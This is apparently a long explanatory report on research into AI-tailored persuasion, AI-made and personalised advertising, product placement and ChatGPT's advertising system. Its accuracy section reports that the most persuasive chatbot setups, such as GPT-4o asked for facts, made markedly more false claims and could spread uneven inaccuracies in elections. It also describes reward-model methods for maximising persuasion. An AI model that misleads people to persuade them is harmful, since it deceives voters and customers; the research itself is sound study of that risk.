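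The gain from tailoring alone is smaller. Without personal facts, GPT-4's odds were about 22 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that chance could explain. With the facts, its odds were 1.81 times a human's, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by nearly half (1.81 / 1.22 ≈ 1.48). That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. This gain only just reached statistical significance, and it comes from 150 debates with the facts and 150 without.

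The debates were also unusual in ways that may have favoured tailoring. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, which was not necessarily their own. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence and may have made choosing the right argument for the opponent more important than in a longer exchange.

### Experiments that found little or none

In an experiment with 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues while participants waited. Some people read a message tailored to facts about them, such as their age, education and party. Others read a mismatched message, tailored to false facts about them, or a generic one that GPT-4 wrote without any information about them. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with no message.

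| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message was more persuasive than the tailored one, but the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic message did significantly better. Messages based on nine facts were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

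Hackenburg and Margetts offered three possible reasons. The best argument on these issues may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or it may have represented a group's typical opinion accurately but produced stereotyped messages, which would put off the many members who don't fit the stereotype.

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fuller profile, including religion, income, occupation and home city, and told it not to mention these facts openly. They found no clear gain in persuasion.

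A much larger experiment could detect gains of well under a point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

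- They gave the model the person's first rating and the person's own written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with these answers and with nine other facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of that. The untailored chatbots could also respond to what people typed, so the 0.43 points are the added effect of giving a model information about the person before the conversation started.

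### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Matz and colleagues, like Simchon and colleagues, mostly asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, which is a poor guide to whether it changes minds. In one of the ChatGPT experiments, for example, 320 people each saw one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. They rated the versions that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but they did not offer significantly more money for the phone or for the politician's campaign.

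The choice of comparison matters at least as much. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, tailored messages came out 1.7 points ahead of mismatched messages but 1.4 points behind generic ones, and neither average difference was significant. If they had tested only matched and mismatched messages, as many earlier studies did, tailoring would have appeared to help. Matz and colleagues acknowledged that most of their results could not show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts.

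Researchers also disagree about whether the models had the right information. In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages enough. They also thought a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics", and that psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts summarise these points in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024).

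Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. Their participants had barely noticed the tailoring. People who read a correctly tailored message were only about four points more likely than readers of the generic one to say that it would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. But they found the second point puzzling, because age, race and party strongly influence political opinions and campaigns can get this information, while they seldom know a voter's personality. They added that they had never claimed AI tailoring could not work, only that it was not guaranteed to.

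The later experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues weakens the argument that the data were too thin. People's reasons for a political opinion should be a better guide to what might change it than their age or party, yet giving those reasons to the model made its messages less than a point more persuasive. The experiment did not test personality, so Teeny and Matz could still be right about that, but their evidence comes from messages based on one trait at a time rather than a rich profile.

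Two experiments on charity appeals made all the relevant comparisons and used small amounts of real money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, sorted 1,300 Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw six short posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were tailored to the reader's group, some were generic, and some were tailored to the opposite group, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal meant for young, left-wing women with no religion.

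In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. The researchers changed only the human writers between the two experiments. Those in the first had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were members of the public who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, and readers in the second rated its tailored and generic posts almost identically. The extra donations may therefore be due more to the new writers than to the model, although the experiment could not reliably separate the two effects.

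Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader raised less money in the first experiment. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. Human writers' mismatched posts got about the same ratings as their generic ones, perhaps because the humans had tailored them less heavily.

Research on counterspeech, or replies meant to calm or challenge the writers of abusive posts, has found similarly mixed results. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to abuse on Reddit with a small model, LLaMA2-13B. Recruited readers found the replies more persuasive when the model was given the preceding messages and some of the abuser's earlier posts. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse than generic ones.

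The readers had not written the abuse themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether the replies would change anyone's behaviour. Cima and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured behaviour. In that experiment, AI replies tailored to the hateful post made later posts more toxic, while a generic warning reduced hateful posting.

### What added more than tailoring

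Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive, and all those in the next table increased persuasion more than tailoring did.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Asking the model for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive replies | 2.32 |
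| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94–3.60 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a message from that model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

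Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage for conversation, but their exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the British experiment averaged nine. Argyle and colleagues also kept the core arguments much the same in the messages and the conversations. A longer conversation can hold more arguments and evidence than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the extra material rather than the back-and-forth. The results from Chen and colleagues also suggest this, since their three-minute video was about as persuasive as a chatbot.

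The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. They differ in their post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from general text, which shapes how it behaves. OpenAI has not published the details, so the researchers could not tell which part of the post-training made the newer version more persuasive.

In their own post-training, they also used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model" to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could use the method without going through a large AI company. The leading commercial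 models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no detectable gain.

The researchers also compared eight instructions. The model was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Those conversations moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that adapt more closely to the listener did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which comes from doorstep campaigning and relies on listening and personal stories.

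Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This helps explain why tailoring added so little. If people change their minds mainly because they hear a lot of apparent evidence, the same evidence will persuade many kinds of people.

### Voters and candidates

Conversation with a chatbot can also affect how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. They ran the experiments during the elections.

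PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that conversations of about six minutes with AI moved Americans' support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained when researchers contacted people again weeks later. The initial shift is larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements, but well below the 9.4-point average for policy conversations in the British experiment. Voters had probably already heard much more about Trump and Harris than about some of the 707 policy issues in that experiment.

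The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The result does not show how many voters would start such a conversation during a real campaign.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots were also among the least accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and on a sample of them its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not, but the share was lower in some of the most persuasive conditions.

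When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. This version was about 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one. The reward model reduced the accuracy of the open models by a little over two points.

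The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British experiment and the election study, said in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation for the link between false claims and persuasion is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of solid ones and adds doubtful ones.

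Persuasion and accuracy may not have to conflict. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models almost five points more accurate without making them less persuasive. A sender could also check the claims before using them, which is practical for one generic message but much harder for a million different conversations.

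The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation.

The election study found that inaccuracy can also favour one side. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that chatbots could end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". One candidate's supporters might then hear more false claims than the other's.

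### Bodily signals and long memory

Most of these experiments gave the model a few fixed facts. A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In half the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to work out how they felt and adjust its tone.

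Before the researchers told them about this, participants rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all the conversations that participants started with a clear view, 25 of the 47 with the sensing chatbot moved them towards its side, compared with 12 of the 46 with the ordinary one.

The bodily signals may not have caused the difference, because the ordinary chatbot lacked both the readings and the instructions to adjust its tone. In an earlier check, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the model had only the instructions, which suggests that the readings did affect its style. But the sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, and may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive. A fairer comparison would give both chatbots the same instructions and give one false readings. With only 24 participants,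 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A chatbot that remembers its users could learn far more about them than a survey does. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for selling insurance over repeated conversations. The software keeps a summary of each conversation with a customer persona, an estimate of how close the persona is to buying, and a record of which discounts it asked for and which concessions worked. Before each reply, the software retrieves eight earlier lessons that seem relevant. It is unclear how well this would work on real customers.

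The closest large trial with real people tested a chatbot that gave advice rather than one that tried to persuade. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had no information about them. Repeated use had more influence than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice, so it could matter to an advertiser or a campaign. However, the trial lasted only five days, and some people use the same assistant for months or years.

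Longer conversations may not improve tailoring by themselves. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), one language model scored another's attempts at persuasion. In a six-turn debate, scores for personalisation stopped rising earlier than scores for persuasive effect. Because a model gave the scores, they are only weak evidence of how people would respond.

Persuasion research also lags behind the technology. Wei and colleagues published their results in November 2026, using GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used the most recent models of any of these experiments with people, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people in November 2025. Claude had the largest effect on both issues and Grok the smallest. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was more than 1.5 times Grok's. The experiment compared models and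 instructions, but did not test whether personal information made any of them more persuasive.

Newer models may be better at working out what would persuade a particular person, but they may also write better generic messages, so the gain from tailoring could grow, shrink or stay the same. To find out, researchers would need to give a current model months of a person's real conversations and test whether its tailored arguments persuade more than its best generic ones. No published trial seems to have done this.

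## Do AI-made and personalised advertisements sell more?

Most experiments on tailoring by language models measured opinions rather than sales. A shop can use a model to make its advertisements without tailoring them to each customer, or tailor them without using a model. A test that compares tailored AI advertisements with generic human-written ones therefore can't show which change helped.

Purchases are the best evidence of whether AI-made or personalised advertisements sell more, followed by clicks and then stated preferences. However, purchases are so rare that only very large tests can detect a change in them.

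### What people say they prefer

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first tested slogans tailored to personality. GPT-3.5 wrote two slogans for a phone, one aimed at people high in openness and the other at people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. The researchers showed these to 400 people, along with human-written slogans for the same two types from an earlier study. People whose personality fitted the slogan gave the AI and human versions similar ratings. When participants chose their favourite of the four, the split was nearly even, with 51.1 per cent choosing an AI slogan.

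People high in openness rated the AI slogan meant for them 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else, but they may just like phone advertisements more. People high in neuroticism liked theirs no better than other people did. The study didn't include an untailored slogan, so it can't show whether a tailored slogan works better than a good generic one.

A second study showed 800 people complete advertisements with pictures, this time without tailoring. Participants preferred the AI version 59.1 per cent of the time. Its lead was largest for appeals to expert authority (63 per cent) and to the product's popularity (62.5 per cent), and was not clear for "limited offer" appeals. However, each group of 200 people seems to have compared only one pair of advertisements, so the result may depend on just four pairs of advertisements.

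However, a study that attracted attention in September 2026 found that human-made advertisements still performed better than AI-made ones. Ipsos, a market research company that sells advertising tests, produced the study with Syracuse University. It came out in May as *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026). *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported it to political campaigners, although the study tested only commercial brands.

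The researchers started with ten 30-second advertisements from major brands. They had Google's Gemini model reconstruct the brief behind each one and write a new list of shots, which OpenAI's Sora 2 turned into a video. Among 3,000 American viewers, the human-made advertisements scored 14 per cent higher than the AI-made ones on Ipsos's index of short-term sales impact and 17 per cent higher on its long-term index. Ipsos calculates both indexes from survey measures, such as whether viewers remember the brand, rather than from sales. It reports that high scores have coincided with larger sales increases in the past.

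Nobody edited the AI videos, while the human-made ones were finished professional work. The study therefore gives little evidence about agencies that use AI and then improve the result. It also compared only ten pairs, and the gap between the AI and human versions varied. Both Cheerios advertisements scored near the top of Ipsos's database, but the human version for the pet shop Chewy was the best of all 20 advertisements, while the AI version was average.

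The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A picture with a slogan is easier to generate than a 30-second story, and Ipsos found that the best AI videos were plain product advertisements that presented a problem and a solution.

### Clicks on AI-made advertisements

In the small advertisements that appear beside online articles, AI-made pictures get about as many clicks on average as human-made ones. In *AI in disguise*, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used records from Taboola, which places such advertisements. They compared 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers that had run both kinds of picture under the same campaign conditions. AI pictures did better only when they didn't look AI-made to people who rated them without knowing their origin. The advertisers had chosen which pictures to run, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test.

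The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a more favourable result from a field study on Google's display network, where advertisements made entirely by AI got 19 per cent more clicks. Using AI to modify human designs brought no gain, and labelling advertisements as AI-generated cut clicks by 31 per cent. By contrast, Greenwood reports that most people in the Ipsos study said learning that an advertisement was AI-generated did not affect their opinion of the brand. People's stated opinions of AI advertising may therefore be a poor guide to what they click on.

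Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per person in 40 minutes. Independent raters thought their text was better and their pictures worse.

The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, getting 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. They found no difference between the two kinds of team in click-through rate or cost per click. The margin of error for the click-through rate runs from about 6 per cent lower with an AI partner to 4 per cent higher, so any real difference is probably small. Both kinds of team could generate pictures with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of an AI partner and did not compare advertisements made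 with AI to those made without it.

Meta tested whether click records could be used to train a model to write better advertisements. Its advertisers had long tried out several texts with the same picture. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used the click records from these trials to train a scoring model that predicted which of two texts would get more clicks. They then had a text generator write advertisements and adjusted it to favour those that scored well, with a penalty for length.

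For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this generator, called AdLlama, or one that it had trained only to imitate selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the others, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent. The comparison was with an earlier AI model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better than people. AdLlama users also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their advertisements, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more to choose from. None of the gain came from tailoring the text to individual readers.

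### When two advertisements reach different people

Suppose a shoe shop tests two advertisements, one of which mentions marathons. The platform randomly assigns half its users to each advertisement. Within each half, though, its software chooses who sees the advertisement based on who seems likely to respond. Runners make up 80 per cent of the people who see the marathon advertisement and 20 per cent of those who see the other one.

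Suppose that runners click on 3 per cent of shoe advertisements and other people on 1 per cent, whichever version they see. The marathon advertisement gets a click-through rate of 2.6 per cent and the other gets 1.4 per cent. The marathon advertisement looks nearly twice as effective, although neither group is more likely to click on it. Researchers call this divergent delivery. It is a particular problem for tests of tailoring, because the software is likely to show a message written for runners mostly to runners. Eckles and colleagues raised the same objection to the personality experiments on Facebook.

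Ju and Aral reduced the problem by running so many advertisements that odd delivery of any one would have little effect on the results. They divided the advertisements among 400 campaigns in separate areas and adjusted for each campaign's spending. Their results still depend on how X's software delivers advertisements. This is not a problem for an advertiser that plans to use X, but it means the results do not show whether the two kinds of advertisement would do equally well with the same viewers.

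### Personalised messages sent directly

A sender can avoid divergent delivery by choosing the recipients itself and messaging them directly. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, did this when they tested personalised WhatsApp videos on existing customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), software used 10 to 15 minutes of footage to create a digital double of the brand's spokesperson, which greeted customers by name and suggested a product based on their past purchases. Someone who had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, might hear about cleaning sheets. The retailer's marketing staff controlled the wording.

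The personalised videos had a click-through rate 6.5 percentage points higher than a generic video and 9.4 points higher than personalised pictures. The generic video therefore beat the personalised pictures by about three points, so format mattered as well as tailoring. Because the generic video carried a general message about the brand, some of the personalised videos' gain may have come from suggesting a particular product, which a generic video could also do. Each customer saw only one advertisement, and the novelty of hearing a spokesperson say their name could wear off.

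The researchers estimated that once the spokesperson had been filmed, 10,000 personalised videos would cost just under $10,000, or about $1 each. At that price, 100 videos cost $100 and bring 6.5 more clicks than a generic video, so each extra click costs about $15. Personalisation would pay only if each extra click earned the retailer more than that.

*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three randomised experiments with more than a million users of a video game company. Emails revised by AI raised the click rate by up to 20 per cent, but AI-written and personalised emails had varying effects on whether customers stayed in the long term.

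### From clicks to purchases

Extra clicks may come from curious people or from customers who would have bought anyway. One headline in the Taboola study, "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", probably attracted many people who did not need a gazebo.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which they found too infrequent to work with. Suppose 100,000 impressions bring 3,100 clicks and 2 per cent of those lead to a sale, making 62 sales. Another 200 clicks would add four sales if the new visitors bought at the same rate, but only one if they were mostly curious. Chance alone could easily change total sales by more than either amount. Measuring only clicks can also miss a real gain, as in the beauty advertising experiment by Matz and colleagues, where matching advertisements to personality raised purchases but not clicks.

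Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had enough data to measure purchases. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, they analysed randomised experiments at a large online retailer that sells in more than 100 countries. The table shows how results changed when the retailer added AI-written text in three places.

| AI-written text | Compared with | Change in share buying | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
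| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −2.3%* | −4.5%* |
| Marketing notifications on phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | +3.0% | +1.6%* |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +1.3% | +2.1% |

\* Chance could explain the difference. For the Google titles, the third column is the share of products that sold at all.

The test of advertising titles covered 1.2 million products over 12 days in January 2024. The results are compatible with anything from a 12 per cent loss of sales to a 3 per cent gain. Products with AI-written titles got fewer views as well as fewer clicks, so the wording may have affected where Google showed them. Fang and colleagues think the model, which had no special training in advertising, left out keywords that help a product appear in searches.

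The notifications come closest to mass-customised persuasion. On one day in December 2023, the retailer sent notifications to 13.7 million people. The model had written 2.7 million different messages for those in the AI group. Assignment to that group led to about 48 more buyers per million people. Only about 40 per cent of the group received AI-written messages, so the effect on those people could have been two and a half times as large. People in the AI group were also less likely to return the products they bought, which suggests that the messages had not misled them. But the retailer changed both the writer and the number of versions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of tailoring from that of better or fresher writing.

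Of the three, only the product descriptions clearly raised sales, though they were not tailored to individuals. Nearly half the products had previously had little or no written description, so the comparison was often between a new description and almost none. Even so, a 2.1 per cent rise is large for text that costs almost nothing to write. It is about twice what the typical brand studied by Shapiro and colleagues would gain by doubling its television advertising.

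### When every competitor has the tool

These experiments compared people or advertisers that had the new tool with others that did not. A shop might gain the same advantage at first and lose it when its competitors adopt the tool too. Suppose two shoe shops each have 500 customers a month. One starts using AI advertisements and wins 50 customers from the other. When the second shop adopts the same tool, it wins them back, and both return to 500. If either shop then stopped using the tool, it would lose 50 customers to the other.

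Fang and colleagues note that competition of this kind could offset the gains they measured. It may also have affected Meta's trial, in which advertisers with AdLlama competed for the same users' attention as advertisers without it. If some of the extra clicks would otherwise have gone to advertisers without AdLlama, giving it to everyone would raise clicks by less than 6.7 per cent.

Even if every advertiser got more clicks, the platform might keep much of the benefit. If a click is worth $1 to each advertiser, increasing the click-through rate from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent raises the value of an impression from 3.1 to 3.3 cents. Advertisers competing for the same space can afford to bid more, which pushes up the price of that space.

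Competition cancels less of the gain when an advertisement brings in new buyers instead of taking them from a rival. A clear description may persuade someone to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought, and a small shop that could never afford to film an advertisement may reach customers who had not heard of it. But it could become harder for an advertisement to stand out. Ju and Aral found that the text of advertisements made with an AI partner was more alike than the text written by pairs of people. If most shops use similar models, an advertisement that looks and sounds different may become more valuable, whether a person or a machine made it.

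## What happens when advertising is part of the content, from product placement to chatbots?

A company can avoid competing with other advertisements by paying for its product to appear inside entertainment or other content, which is called product placement. Viewers can leave the room during a commercial break, but they can't avoid a drink on the hero's table without missing the scene, and they may not realise that somebody paid to put it there. A chatbot could go further by favouring a sponsor's products when it makes recommendations in its own words, without showing any advertisement.

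### From floor wax to digital insertion

When sponsors controlled American radio programmes, they could have their goods written into the script. On *Fibber McGee and Molly*, a comedy that Johnson's Wax paid for, the announcer played a friend who dropped in on the couple and turned the conversation to floor wax. Listeners knew this was advertising, and the show played it as a joke. Television sponsors could also keep things off the screen. Camel cigarettes sponsored NBC's evening news from 1949, and the company reportedly banned film of anyone smoking a cigar except Winston Churchill.

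After the networks took control of programmes, companies made their own deals with producers. The best-known example is *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* (1982), in which a boy lures an alien with a trail of sweets. The film-makers wanted to use M&M's, but their manufacturer, Mars, refused, so they used Hershey's Reese's Pieces. Hershey paid no fee, but agreed to spend about $1 million on advertising that linked the sweets to the film. Sales of Reese's Pieces reportedly rose by 65 per cent. Nobody can tell how much of that came from the scene itself, because the brand was only a few years old, the film was an enormous hit, and Hershey also advertised the connection.

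The research firm PQ Media estimated that companies spent about $23 billion worldwide on product placement in 2021. Such estimates are rough because many companies provide free goods or joint publicity instead of paying money.

A company can now arrange product placement after a programme has been filmed. In 2011, technicians added advertisements to the background of repeats of the American comedy *How I Met Your Mother*, for films that had not existed when the episodes were recorded. In 2022, Amazon and the streaming service Peacock both promoted tools for adding products to finished programmes. Because a streaming service sends each household its own copy of a programme, two neighbours could watch the same scene with different drinks on the table. This would be a limited form of mass-customised product placement, since the actors still can't mention a drink that wasn't there when they said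 their lines.

### Recognising a sales pitch

Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant, and you later learn that the owner pays her for each booking. You would probably trust her praise less. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright gave the name "persuasion knowledge" to what people know about how and why others try to influence them. People build it up over a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches. Once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they can discount it, argue with it or ignore it.

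People who notice an attempt to persuade them may also decide that it's reasonable. Most shoppers know that a shop assistant wants to sell them something and still find the advice useful. To resist, people have to notice the attempt and then think that it matters.

It takes some effort to notice that someone is trying to persuade you. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, people considered a scene in which a shop assistant flatters a customer. Those who were mentally busy with something else were less likely to suspect the assistant's motives, unless the motive was obvious. A viewer caught up in a story, or a shopper explaining to a chatbot what she needs, is busy in much the same way.

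### What placement does to memory, attitudes and sales

If persuasion knowledge matters, the placements people remember best may not be the ones that persuade them. Cristel Russell tested this in 2002 by showing people a specially made comedy episode in which products were either seen or mentioned, and either mattered to the plot or didn't. People remembered a product better when it seemed out of place, for example when a character mentioned it for no reason. But their attitudes towards it improved more when it fitted, either mentioned as part of the plot or seen in the background. An advertiser that judges placements by how many viewers remember them could therefore choose a less persuasive one.

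Elizabeth Cowley and Chris Barron found in a 2008 study that prominent product placements could make viewers who particularly liked a programme think less of the brand, perhaps because the sales pitch interrupted something they were enjoying.

There is much less evidence on sales. Beth Fossen and David Schweidel matched nearly 3,000 placements of 99 brands on American television in autumn 2015 with what people did online. Prominent placements, especially spoken ones, were associated with more online conversation about the brand and more visits to its website. A website visit is closer to a purchase than a good score in a memory test, but many visitors buy nothing. Michael Wiles and Anna Danielova looked instead at share prices, and found that companies with products in successful films of 2002 gained an average of 0.89 per cent in value around the film's opening. For a company worth $10 billion,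 that would be $89 million, which seems a lot for one appearance in one film, so investors may have been too optimistic.

Companies and producers choose which products go into which programmes, so researchers have seldom been able to compare randomly assigned groups of viewers. With digital insertion, a streaming service could show a brand of coffee to a randomly chosen half of its viewers and a plain cup to the rest, then compare what the two groups bought.

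Researchers have run more experiments on disclosure. In a 2012 experiment by Sophie Boerman and colleagues, some viewers saw a notice that a television programme contained advertising. When the notice stayed up for six seconds, they became more critical and liked the brand less. But the notice also made them more likely to remember the brand, whether it lasted three seconds or six. Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled about 60 studies of sponsored content in 2020 and found the same general pattern, in which disclosure increased recognition and resistance and lowered opinions of the brand. On this evidence, a label reduces an advertisement's effect somewhat but doesn't eliminate it.

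### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults saw them if they used the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. Free users could opt out of the advertisements if they accepted fewer messages a day.

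The business grew quickly, and by 31 August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a sixtieth of the rate of spending through Meta's automated tools a year earlier, and roughly $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, many of whom saw no advertisements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, gives totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers that had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and only 20,000 advertisers in late August. Part of the growth probably came from small businesses, which had been able to buy advertisements themselves through OpenAI's website since May.

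ChatGPT's advertisements look more like a commercial break than a product placement. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a separate unit below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI labels it sponsored and promises that advertisements do not influence the answers.

The advertisement depends on the conversation, so someone who asks for recipes may see one for a meal kit. To choose it, the system uses what the person is asking about and, if they allow it, some information from their past chats and the advertisements they have responded to. Advertisers can provide "context hints" describing the kinds of conversation that suit their product. These hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that the advertisement will appear.

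EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how advertisements are selected for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements with similar embeddings. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests advertisements. Other software removes those that break the rules, have run out of budget or don't seem relevant. An auction then decides which advertisement wins and what the advertiser pays, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it. This process runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other.

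OpenAI's ad auction, like Meta's, takes account of relevance as well as money. OpenAI calls it "relevance-weighted" and second-price, and suggests starting with a bid of $3 to $5 a click. Suppose two shops want to appear below a conversation about training for a marathon. A running shop bids $4 a click and gets a relevance score of 0.9, while a shop that mostly sells sandals bids $5 and gets 0.6. If the auction multiplies bid by relevance, the running shop wins by 3.6 to 3.0. In a second-price auction, it pays only what it needed to beat its rival, about $3.33 a click (3.0 ÷ 0.9). OpenAI's exact formula may differ from this one.

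OpenAI also advises advertisers to supply many versions of an advertisement, each with its own angle, so that the system has more chances of finding a match. A running shop might write one about injuries, another about price and a third about racing. The advertiser still writes these in advance or makes them with AI tools, and the system chooses among them. Meta's platforms tailor advertising by selection in much the same way, but a chatbot message saying that someone's knees hurt after ten miles is a better clue to what she wants at that moment than years of "Likes".

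### What the advertiser learns

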